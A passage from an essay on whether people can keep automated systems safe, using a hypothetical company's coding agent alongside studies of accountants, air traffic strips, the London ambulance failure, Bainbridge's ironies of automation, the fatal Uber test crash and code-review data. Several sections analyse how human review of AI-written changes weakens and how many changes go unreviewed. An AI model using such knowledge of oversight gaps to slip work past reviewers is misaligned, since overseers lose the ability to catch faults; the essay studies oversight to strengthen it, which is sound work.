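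*Transition to Human-AI Work*, Ruissalo's study of accountants, shows how checking can change while the rule stays the same. Ruissalo carried out 66 interviews over two years at a Finnish company that was introducing an AI system to fill in account and tax codes for invoices. The system had been piloted but still made many errors, including in entries it marked as certain to be correct. The accountants had to check almost everything, and in doing so came to understand better why particular invoices needed particular codes.

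After the developers fixed the worst problems, the accountants looked individually at only those entries for which the system's confidence was low. They approved the rest from a report at the end of the process, which listed the values without the details of each invoice, and went back to an invoice only if a value looked unusual. The accountants were still responsible for validating every entry, but some wondered whether they had begun to take the system's suggestions for granted.

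Ruissalo did not measure how many errors got past them, so the study cannot show that their catch rate fell. But it does suggest that people may check less carefully as a system becomes more reliable, which could cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose the coding agent's fault rate drops from 5% to 1%, so that only 10 of its 1,000 weekly changes are faulty. If reviewers who rarely see a fault now catch only half of the faulty changes, 5 still reach customers each week, the same number as before.

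After launch, the researchers would want to know whether reviewers still ask each other questions, whether newcomers still get to review, and whether anyone refuses a change when a deadline is close. They could also use records to calculate two measures from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that would suit the company: the share of changes that somebody other than the author has formally reviewed, and the number of human comments per thousand changed lines in those reviews.

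*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) warns that such numbers can mix human reviewing with automated reviewing and with instructions to the agent. A programmer who types "now update the documentation as well" has left a comment, but may not have read the code.

Socio-technical researchers would see a warning sign if a reviewer approved more and more changes while writing fewer comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among people reviewing agents' changes to open-source software, though they could not rule out that the agents had improved. The engineers' test, which plants twenty faults for reviewers to find, would help to show whether reviewers had become less careful, so socio-technical researchers have good reason to borrow it.

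They would also pay attention to new rules about who may approve what. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon, after several outages, planned to have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied having such a requirement. It said only one of the incidents it had discussed was related to AI, and none involved AI-written code. If the imaginary company adopted this rule, its engineers would probably add a second safeguard to their diagram. A socio-technical researcher would ask whether junior reviewers had become less careful because a senior would check the change after them, and what the seniors had stopped doing to make time.

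### What reviewing consists of

Ethnomethodologists would describe how reviewers come to see that something is wrong with a change, rather than forecast the catch rate. The company could use the description to work out what the agent might disturb. Data from code repositories are a poor substitute for this description. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that studies based on such data reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

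In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) observed ten developers who thought aloud as they carried out 34 reviews. The developers first found out what a change was for and why somebody had made it. As they then worked through the code, they decided whether to comment, look for more information, run the program or vote. They had five possible votes, from −2 to +2. A vote of +1 meant that the reviewer approved but wanted somebody else to look too, which a choice between "approve" and "reject" cannot express.

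Heander and colleagues used the developers' questions to build a model of their thinking, so their study was not ethnomethodological. But it shows a way the catch rate can fall that is unrelated to tiredness or trust. A reviewer judges the code against her understanding of its purpose. If the agent has misread the fault report and describes its repair clearly, she may check the code carefully and approve a correct solution to the wrong problem. The engineers should therefore plant some changes of this kind among the ones with ordinary coding mistakes.

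Ethnomethodological research on software testing also raises doubts about what the percentages measure. *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, by Martin, Rooksby and colleagues, draws on thirty days spent at a firm with four programmers. In one test the programmers simulated 10,000 connections to a message server, and 15 failed. One programmer remarked that this was only the test set-up, and they carried on. The team had no written standard for passing, and they decided what was good enough during the test, based on the time left and what they thought customers would do. *Testing in the Wild*, by Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville, reports that programmers at the same firm left one failure alone because it seemed that nobody would notice.

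Code reviewers probably make similar judgements. If they start accepting clumsy repairs under pressure that they used to reject, the company will record fewer faults even though the agent has not improved. The engineers could guard against this by having the same outside programmers judge a sample of changes every few months. Those programmers would also have to decide what counts as a fault, but their standard would not shift with the reviewers' workload.

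### Five predictions and what would count against them

The table applies the five disputed questions to the company. Its predictions are all inferences. Engineers of the broad school would agree with the field researchers on some of them.

| Question | Engineers expect | Field researchers expect | Evidence against the engineers | Evidence against the field researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the work be specified? | After a few revisions, written instructions for reviewing cover nearly every case | Reviewers keep meeting cases that the instructions do not settle | New exceptions appear as often after several revisions as at the start, and some let faults through | Newcomers with only the instructions catch as many faults as experienced reviewers |
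| Does supervision hold? | The catch rate stays near 90% while workload stays within the tested limits | The catch rate drifts as trust and roles change, even with a steady workload | The catch rate falls although workload and reviewing time have not changed | The catch rate stays steady for a year although trust and roles have changed |
| Do test results carry over? | The agent's fault rate in use is close to the rate in a well-designed trial | The fault rate is higher in use, because people describe faults differently and give the agent new kinds of work | The rate is much higher in use, even for kinds of fault that the trial covered | The rate matches the trial although people have changed how they use the agent |
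| Where does safety lie? | Engineers who concentrate on the model expect a better model to prevent more harm than better staffing or rules | Companies with the same agent have very different results, as Barley's hospitals did with the same scanner | The same model causes few faults at one company and many at another | Results follow the version of the model and hardly vary between companies |
| Can fieldwork guide design? | Findings arrive too late, or repeat what tests and records have already shown | A few weeks of observation reveal a problem that the company can still fix | A fieldworker finds a cause of missed faults, before launch, that the trials had not revealed | The company has replaced the agent before the findings arrive, or cannot turn them into a change |

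The company could not tell from the 30 faults a week which side was right about supervision, because both sides expect reviewers to miss more when they have half the time. To find out, it would have to keep the workload steady and see whether the catch rate fell anyway, but few managers would install an agent and then hold back its output for an experiment.

Each side could also explain away a result that contradicts its prediction. Engineers could say the specification left out a condition, and field researchers could credit a steady catch rate to unusually good relations among the reviewers. To make this harder, the company could ask both sides before launch to write down the catch rate they expect after six months and the result that would change their minds.

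## Can work be specified before it is automated?

In the software company, engineers expect the reviewing instructions to cover nearly every case after a few revisions, while field researchers expect reviewers to keep meeting cases that the instructions do not settle. This disagreement goes back to an argument about plans that Lucy Suchman began with her study of people using a photocopier.

### Navigators, canoes and symbols

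In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) uses an example from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course before he sails and then tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he alters the course before he responds. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

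Suchman argued that the European navigator acts like the Trukese one, whatever his chart shows. The chart helps him think ahead and explain the voyage afterwards, but it doesn't cover every gust. In her terms, a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it. She thought people sensibly leave plans vague because they cannot foresee the details and expect to deal with them on the spot. A walker can manage with a simple map because she can also see the hills, so a machine that has only the map is in a much worse position.

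Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, cognitive scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this badly underrated planning. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) defended the view that thinking consists of operations on symbols. They counted any stored pattern that stands for something as a symbol, even if the person is unaware of it. A driver on a bend follows a rule like "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left" without noticing. Her brain still has to turn what reaches her eyes into "the road curves to the left" before her arms can respond. On this view, even quick, unreflective action needs an internal representation, which a computer program can model. Vera had helped to model an expert player of the video game *Super Mario Bros. 3* in this way.

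Vera and Simon particularly disliked Suchman's example of a canoeist who plans a route through rapids but abandons it and relies on whatever skills she has once she is caught in the current. They replied that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids. In their view, a good plan gives a rough path past the obvious rocks and ways to recover from mistakes. The canoeist can swerve to avoid a rock and then steer back towards the path, and she meets fewer emergencies because she planned.

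In their account, most human plans are strategies. A fixed plan is a list of actions, but a strategy is a rule for choosing the next one:

next action = *f*(what the person perceives now, what she remembers)

A chess player looks many moves ahead to choose a single move, then looks again after her opponent replies. A rule doesn't have to list every exception. Vera and Simon point out that Mother Hubbard could see that her cupboard was bare without checking for every food that wasn't there.

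This is a good answer to anyone who thinks planning means following a script. But a designer still has to write *f*, which can respond only to what the machine detects. The photocopier's help program already followed such a rule, and failed because it could not detect what its users thought they were doing. Vera and Simon also say that experts are unaware of most of the steps in a practised skill. An experienced reviewer's skill may well consist of symbols in her head, but an engineer might not learn what they are by interviewing her.

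The debate therefore mixed a question about minds with a question about design. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, addressed the question about minds by rejecting the idea that brain structures are similar in kind to the symbols people create. The software company needs to answer only the question about design, which is how much of a job somebody can write down before a machine takes it over.

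The two sides were closer on that question than they sounded. Vera and Simon found "no contradiction" between the claims that plans influence people and that much action is a quick response to the situation. They agreed that planning without feedback is ineffective, and they heartily endorsed studying how people use computers. They also attributed to Suchman the view that plans have no causal effect on action. Her claim was weaker: plans do not determine action. A route can influence where a canoeist ends up without settling every stroke. Vera and Simon noticed that she allowed a plan to set the starting conditions.

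Suchman (1993) replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) referred readers to that reply and complained of a "common misreading" in which she thought generalisation impossible. She accepted that general formulations exist, are useful and have consequences. She wanted to know how people produce them and make them work on particular occasions, which fieldworkers can observe.

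### Paper strips in the control room

Around 1990, sociologists and computer scientists from Lancaster University studied the London Air Traffic Control Centre. They paid close attention to flight progress strips (discussed in Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, *Faltering from Ethnography to Design*, 1992), which were paper strips that a computer printed from the airlines' flight plans. Each showed an aircraft's call sign, type, height, route and expected time at a point along it. Staff put the strips in holders and arranged them in racks in front of the controllers.

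When a controller told a pilot to climb, she wrote the new height on the strip, then marked the strip again when the pilot confirmed. If two aircraft might come too close, she could push their strips out of line as a reminder. A colleague who glanced at the rack could see how busy she was and which aircraft needed attention.

The fieldworkers found that controllers who put a strip in place by hand also had to look at it and compare it with its neighbours, which helped them notice conflicts early. "Arrange the strips in order of time" describes the task accurately, and a designer might reasonably conclude that a computer should do it, but automating it could remove a check that nobody had listed.

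American experiments in the early 1990s raised doubts about how much handling the flight strips mattered. Vortac and colleagues, and then Albright and colleagues, had controllers manage simulated traffic when they could not handle the strips or had none. The controllers performed about as well as usual. Those without strips made up for it partly by calling up more flight details on the screen. A short simulation could easily leave out a rare conflict that someone would have noticed from a strip, but the results show that controllers can find other ways to keep track of flights.

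Electronic strips have since replaced paper in many control centres and towers. Canada's air navigation company developed a version that controllers still move and mark by hand, on a touchscreen, and British airports adopted similar displays in the 2000s. Controllers of high-level traffic over England kept paper until 2011, when NATS, the company that runs the service, introduced a system called iFACTS. It predicts aircraft's paths and warns of conflicts up to 18 minutes ahead. The system's engineers specified it rigorously, writing much of the specification in Z, a mathematical notation.

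The Lancaster researchers described what people did with the paper strips, but controllers could eventually do without paper. Once engineers know that a strip records an instruction, flags a conflict and lets a colleague see the workload, they can look for other ways to do those things. This history is evidence against the strong claim that nobody can specify skilled work. It is more consistent with the weaker claim that a first description will leave out something important, and that somebody has to watch the work to find out what.

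### The London ambulances

The London Ambulance Service, unlike the controllers, gave up paper before a replacement was ready. Its staff had written calls on paper forms, and allocators who knew their part of London had picked the crews. On 26 October 1992 the service began relying on a computer system to choose which ambulance to send to each emergency. The system tracked vehicles by radio, and crews pressed buttons to report that they had set off, arrived or become free.

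The official inquiry, which reported in February 1993, found that the design needed almost perfect information about where every vehicle was and what it was doing. The system did not get this information, because radio messages failed to get through and crews sometimes pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle from the one assigned. The computer then sent two ambulances to one patient or chose one that was not the nearest. Warnings about these errors appeared faster than the operators could deal with them. Callers who were still waiting rang again, and frustrated crews followed the procedure less carefully, which gave the computer more wrong information.

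Staff went back to a partly manual method the next day. On 4 November the system slowed and then stopped, because a programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out. The backup did not take over, so staff returned to paper.

The inquiry concluded that for the first two days the computer had not failed technically and had largely done what its designers intended. The design itself was at fault. The inquiry was equally critical of the organisation. Managers had set an impossible timetable, hired a supplier with no experience of a system like this, and put it into use with known faults, incomplete testing and patchy training. They had also expected the computer to force changes in working practices they had not managed to agree with staff. The requirements document was detailed and prescriptive, but ambulance crews had little part in writing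 it.

An engineer can fairly call this bad systems engineering, since proper testing would probably have caught the memory fault and shown how the design handled missing information. A field researcher can point to the crews who swapped vehicles, which did little harm under the old method because a crew could tell the allocator over the radio. The people writing the requirements might never have thought to ask about these swaps. Both explanations fit, and so many things were wrong at once that it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most.

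The ambulance service introduced another computerised dispatch system in 1996, after building it in stages and involving staff much more, and it worked well enough to win an award from the British Computer Society. People could specify ambulance dispatch after all, although the managers had also allowed more time and repaired some of their relations with the staff.

### Printing first and recording afterwards

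Staff who still control the work can often get round a poor specification. *Workflow from Within and Without* (1995), by John Bowers, Graham Button and Wes Sharrock, studies a British printing firm that had installed workflow software. Such software represents a job as a series of steps and records who does each one and when.

The print staff already had ways to keep work moving. They looked ahead to coming jobs and sometimes started one before its paperwork was complete. They moved jobs between machines, and those with less to do helped colleagues who had fallen behind. The software was built for jobs that followed the official order of steps. Recording each step as it happened interrupted the printing, so staff printed in their usual way and entered the details later, which produced records of an orderly process that had not taken place.

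An auditor who relied on those records would have learned little about how the firm printed anything. But the firm could not get rid of the software, because its contract with a customer required it to account for the work this way. The customer reasonably wanted to know what it was paying for, and it couldn't find that out from the printers' habit of helping each other.

### The case for fixed categories

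Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford University, defended this kind of record in an argument with Suchman. He and Fernando Flores had developed The Coordinator, an e-mail program in which people labelled their messages as requests, promises or reports that a job was finished. The labels came from speech act theory, which classifies what people say by what they do in saying it. Suchman objected in *Do Categories Have Politics?* that the program imposed discipline on an organisation's members.

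Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather's small business. His grandfather paid for things from his pocket and put his customers' money back into it. This worked while he had an employee or two, but as the business grew, he and the tax authorities needed records of what had come in and for what. In a company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers, people cannot rely on knowing each other personally. They need shared categories to check what strangers have promised and done.

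Winograd called the belief that the labels captured everything people meant "a dangerous form of blindness". He agreed with Suchman that explicit labels suit some settings better than others, and that the people whose work they describe must help create them. In his experience, the approach had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He suggested that people tend to welcome explicit structure where they already use forms, and resent it where they have managed with ordinary e-mail.

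In her 1995 reply, Suchman wrote that her main concern was who defines the categories and who has to live with them. Even if The Coordinator did make an organisation run more smoothly, she would still ask whose interests the resulting order served. She accepted that categories can help people as well as constrain them, and that only research on a particular system can show which. She had not done that research on The Coordinator; her criticism came from reading what its designers had written. Winograd was judging his own approach and gave no figures for its successes.

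Both arguments apply to the word "done" in the software company. Suppose the agent marks a fault as done when its repair passes the tests, but the support staff would call it done when the customer stops complaining. As Winograd would insist, the company needs one definition before it can count anything. But if the manager chooses the tests because they give a better monthly figure, the support staff have good reason to ask Suchman's question.

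### Who specifies the work for a language model

Winograd also had a practical reason for his categories. The programs people knew how to build in 1994 could work only with fully defined ones. A language model doesn't need them in the same way. A programmer can type "some of the invoice totals look wrong since Tuesday" and the agent will start looking. The model learned how to respond from a vast number of examples, without anyone writing a rule for that sentence. In Vera and Simon's formula, training, rather than a designer, has produced something that plays the part of *f*.

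Somebody still has to tell the model what the job is. Alcaras and Ricci (*Configuration Work*, 2025) followed eight final-year master's students at Sciences Po, an elite university in Paris, for seven months from September 2024. The students used ChatGPT and similar chatbots in internships, consulting projects and research. They donated about 600 conversations, filled 400 pages with notes and exercises, and met regularly to discuss what had happened. Alcaras and Ricci call the effort of making a general system usable for a particular job "configuration work" and describe four consequences.

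**Discretization**, which means breaking work into pieces that the model can handle, bears most directly on specification. A law student found that the chatbot could not handle what felt to her like a single task until she divided it up and went through it step by step. In older forms of automation, managers or engineers divided the job before the machine was introduced, but here the person doing the job had to divide it alone, after the chatbot was already in use.

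**Cluttering** is the accumulation of small chores such as writing prompts and checking answers. The students had hoped to get better at these chores with practice, but several could not work out why the answers varied. One said that the more precise she made her wording, the more random the results became. Her experience counts against the idea that a better specification always helps.

Over the months, the students also adjusted their expectations of the chatbot, which Alcaras and Ricci call **attunement**. They compared the chatbot to an intern who never learns and needs reminding of everything, but they still found uses for it. One student asked it for scripts before telephone calls because having a script calmed her, although she rarely read it. The fourth consequence is **desaturation**, in which work loses its variety as more of it becomes copying and pasting. One student said that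 tasks he had never found boring became boring once he gave them to the chatbot.

The students found the chatbots good at standardised tasks with precise rules, such as formatting references, so clear specifications still helped where they already existed. On harder tasks, Camille, another law student, discovered how much of her work she had never put into words.

Eight students cannot represent office workers in general. They were also new to their jobs, were paid to take part, and did exercises that encouraged them to examine habits other people might never think about. Nobody measured whether they worked faster or better. Alcaras and Ricci report similar observations from later groups, including artists and cultural producers, but do not claim that every worker will experience all four consequences. The study does describe effort that a count of users would miss.

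### A script that nobody had planned for

Making a model usable sometimes takes more than rewording a prompt. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives one author's account of a university project to let staff without technical training ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund. The records for one faculty would exceed 35,000 rows a year, more than Copilot could take in at once, so he wrote a Python program to combine and summarise them and gave Copilot the summaries.

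He found the office politics harder than the programming. By his account, a manager who was the local expert on computer tools publicly questioned his job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. He eventually took the project to academics in other faculties and a research centre. An engineer's requirements would probably not have covered the manager's feelings about his territory, though they might well have covered the number of rows.

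This is one person's account of a quarrel he took part in, and we do not have the manager's side. The manager may have had good reason to worry about an unofficial program that processed university records. Lee and colleagues themselves call the result a "shadow system", one that operates outside the organisation's official controls, and say that such systems can hide the labour that keeps them going. The printers' late record-keeping also left work that people relied on out of the official picture.

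### Agents that divide the job themselves

Both accounts describe AI from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents can take over some of the chores. An agent can open the relevant files, divide a job into steps and run the result to see whether it works. A current coding agent could probably write the university's Python program if asked. Stripe's engineers start their agents with a chat message, and they merge so many of the resulting changes that they can't be writing out every step in advance. This is evidence that configuration work won't always take as much effort as it took the students in Paris.

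But the agents also had Stripe's automated tests, which already specify much of what the software must do. This is partly why the message can be short. Camille had no such tests for legal reasoning, where a colleague has to read the argument to judge whether it is sound. If this explanation is right, agents with loose instructions should do well in workplaces that have already written down what counts as correct, and less well where people settle it among themselves. An agent that did equally good work without such tests would be evidence against the explanation. A weekly total of merged changes is not enough to test it, because the total doesn't show how many requests the agents misunderstood or how much explaining the engineers did along the way.

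When a company stops telling an agent how to do a job, it is also less able to predict what the agent will try, so it needs stricter written rules about what the agent can access. Vera and Simon suggested that planning matters most where people cannot easily recover from a mistake, and Suchman's argument is compatible with this. The software company can therefore decide before installation that the agent will have no password to the live database. It can wait to define a good fault report until programmers have written a few hundred for the agent and seen which ones it misreads.

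## Can a human supervisor keep an automated system safe?

The software company still relies on a programmer to reject its agent's bad changes, however little access it gives the agent. Engineers expect her to keep rejecting them at workloads that have been tested, while field researchers expect her checking to weaken as trust and roles change. Both groups draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about people supervising automated industrial plants, but field researchers tend to cite her argument, while engineers tend to cite her remedies.

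### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still have to deal with the designer's own mistakes and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

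Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than normal.

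Supervisors also need to know how the plant behaves, which people learn and remember by running it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later supervisors would not have. Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but nobody can prepare this way for an emergency.

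Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Finally, the company probably installed the automatic system because it makes decisions better than the operator does. The operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Someone whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions may not be able to assess them either. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

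Only part of this applies to the software company. A reviewer reads one change after another instead of waiting for a rare alarm, and a change can wait over a weekend, unlike an emergency at a chemical plant. Bainbridge thought people could be "impressive problem solvers" when not under time pressure. But programmers who no longer write repairs still lose practice, and a manager can bring back the time pressure by setting a daily review quota.

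### The engineers' answer

Much of the engineers' answer is in the same paper. Bainbridge argued that the response to a failure should depend on the time available. If a failure can do harm within seconds, the machine has to respond by itself. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the plant down by hand. If they have less time than that but more than a few seconds, they can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly in a realistic simulator.

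She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. To keep up their skills, operators could run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator.

Aviation has used this combination successfully. Crews used to fly working aircraft into hillsides they could not see. In the 1970s US regulators began requiring large airliners to carry a device that sounds an alarm when the ground is too close, and such crashes became much rarer. Pilots don't have to watch for hours for something that almost never happens, and when the alarm sounds they make a climb they have practised.

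Air traffic managers in Europe also limit how many aircraft may enter a controller's area in an hour and hold the rest on the ground. The software company could likewise cap the agent's output at what its reviewers can read. But workload limits help only if the organisation keeps to them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. That night, one controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years.

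Bainbridge warned against making the automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers could also stop trusting the agent if the software company plants faults among the agent's changes. The company could reduce this risk by telling reviewers about the practice and revealing each planted fault afterwards. Airport screening systems do this when they add a false image of a weapon to the X-ray of a bag.

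*The ironies of human factors* makes a deeper criticism, pointing out that few of the engineers' remedies would work if people did not vary how they do the job. Bainbridge had noticed the same thing about procedures. Because procedures cannot cover every event, companies train operators to follow instructions but rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't apply. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to her argument with case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies had persisted despite large improvements in technology.

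### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when supervision fails, people often blame the person nearest the machine. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over what the technology did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

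One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light went out when the control system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve responded, so it is hard to blame the operators for their mistake.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder test of the idea. On 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a car that Uber was testing hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*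 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving itself at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, bringing Herzberg within an attentive driver's normal view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
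| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.02 | About to hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The operator had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It identified her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

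Uber's decisions had left the car dependent on the operator's attention. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It delayed braking in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take control. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

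Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

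Elish's idea only partly fits this case. The operator had a brake pedal and a clear view, so she had far more control than the staff at Three Mile Island, and she broke a rule that Uber had taught her. But she could use that control only while she was paying attention, and Uber had good reason to expect her attention to lapse. The NTSB concluded from decades of research on monitoring automation that "humans are very poor at this task".

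The investigators also listed the company's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to counter their complacency as contributing to the crash. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the actions of both the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, still calls it surprising that the board accepted the research on failing vigilance and then named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

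By law the board does not assign blame, but the criminal courts do. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family when prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted, an outcome closer to what Elish described.

Removing all blame from operators could make supervision worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. If each party is accountable for what it controls, the operator should answer for phone use and the company for the brakes and staffing.

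After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, gradually stopped holding back the brakes, and put a second person in the car. Engineers can point out that these were mostly ordinary engineering remedies, but a field researcher would ask why a company with more than 1,000 people in its self-driving division had not adopted them earlier.

### Endoscopists without their AI

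Bainbridge's claim about lost practice is easier to test in medicine, where hospitals record what doctors find. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. These doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen in late 2021, the doctors had it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

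The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex.

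Bainbridge would have predicted this fall, but the study was observational and cannot show that the AI caused it. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Randomised trials generally find that such systems increase detection while doctors are using them, so something else may have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

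Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised more than 2,000 times. The doctors may instead have become less watchful, which could be easier to reverse. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how the two groups perform unaided.

### Code review after a productivity target

The best measurements of what happens to checking in a company come from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. They used records of 196,212 pull requests, which are changes that developers submit for others to review and merge into the program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

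| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

To estimate how much AI contributed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

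Socio-technical researchers expected people's roles to change while the official process appeared to continue, and this happened. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes, while reviews with comments became much rarer. The study found no sign that more faults got through, although these researchers had expected that too. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

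So the study supports the prediction about roles but neither confirms nor refutes the one about harm. Reversals reflect only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and the study has no data on customers' complaints, outages or how hard the program has become to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, since a lenient reviewer would keep it high. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people missed, in which case an engineering safeguard made up for the loss of human attention.

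Nor can the study show whether reviewing changed because people trusted the AI or because each reviewer's load had doubled.

The percentages also don't show that people reviewed more changes than before, because the company's total output rose by a factor of 3.1. Assuming the figures share a starting point, for every 100 changes before the target there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a reviewer's comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

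### How closely people review agents' work

Data from public software projects are similarly mixed. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much as before. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

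The study found that people reviewed a smaller share of the changes from accounts that use automation to submit in bulk (at least 300 merged changes in a quarter). That share fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% among repositories that were active throughout. Comments per thousand lines also fell, to 36% of the 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. The lower comment rate could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, but regular contributors were also submitting far more code. If a reviewer leaves the same number of comments on a change twice as long, the rate halves even if they read just as carefully.

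Other studies disagree about how much attention AI-written changes receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people had written with AI received no explicit review before projects closed them. Those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than changes written by people, even though projects merged them faster. At the company with the productivity target, He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

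Reviewers may therefore still read an agent's changes carefully when they open them. The clearer problem at the company was the growing number of changes that nobody opened, which making reviewers more vigilant cannot fix.

### What European law requires

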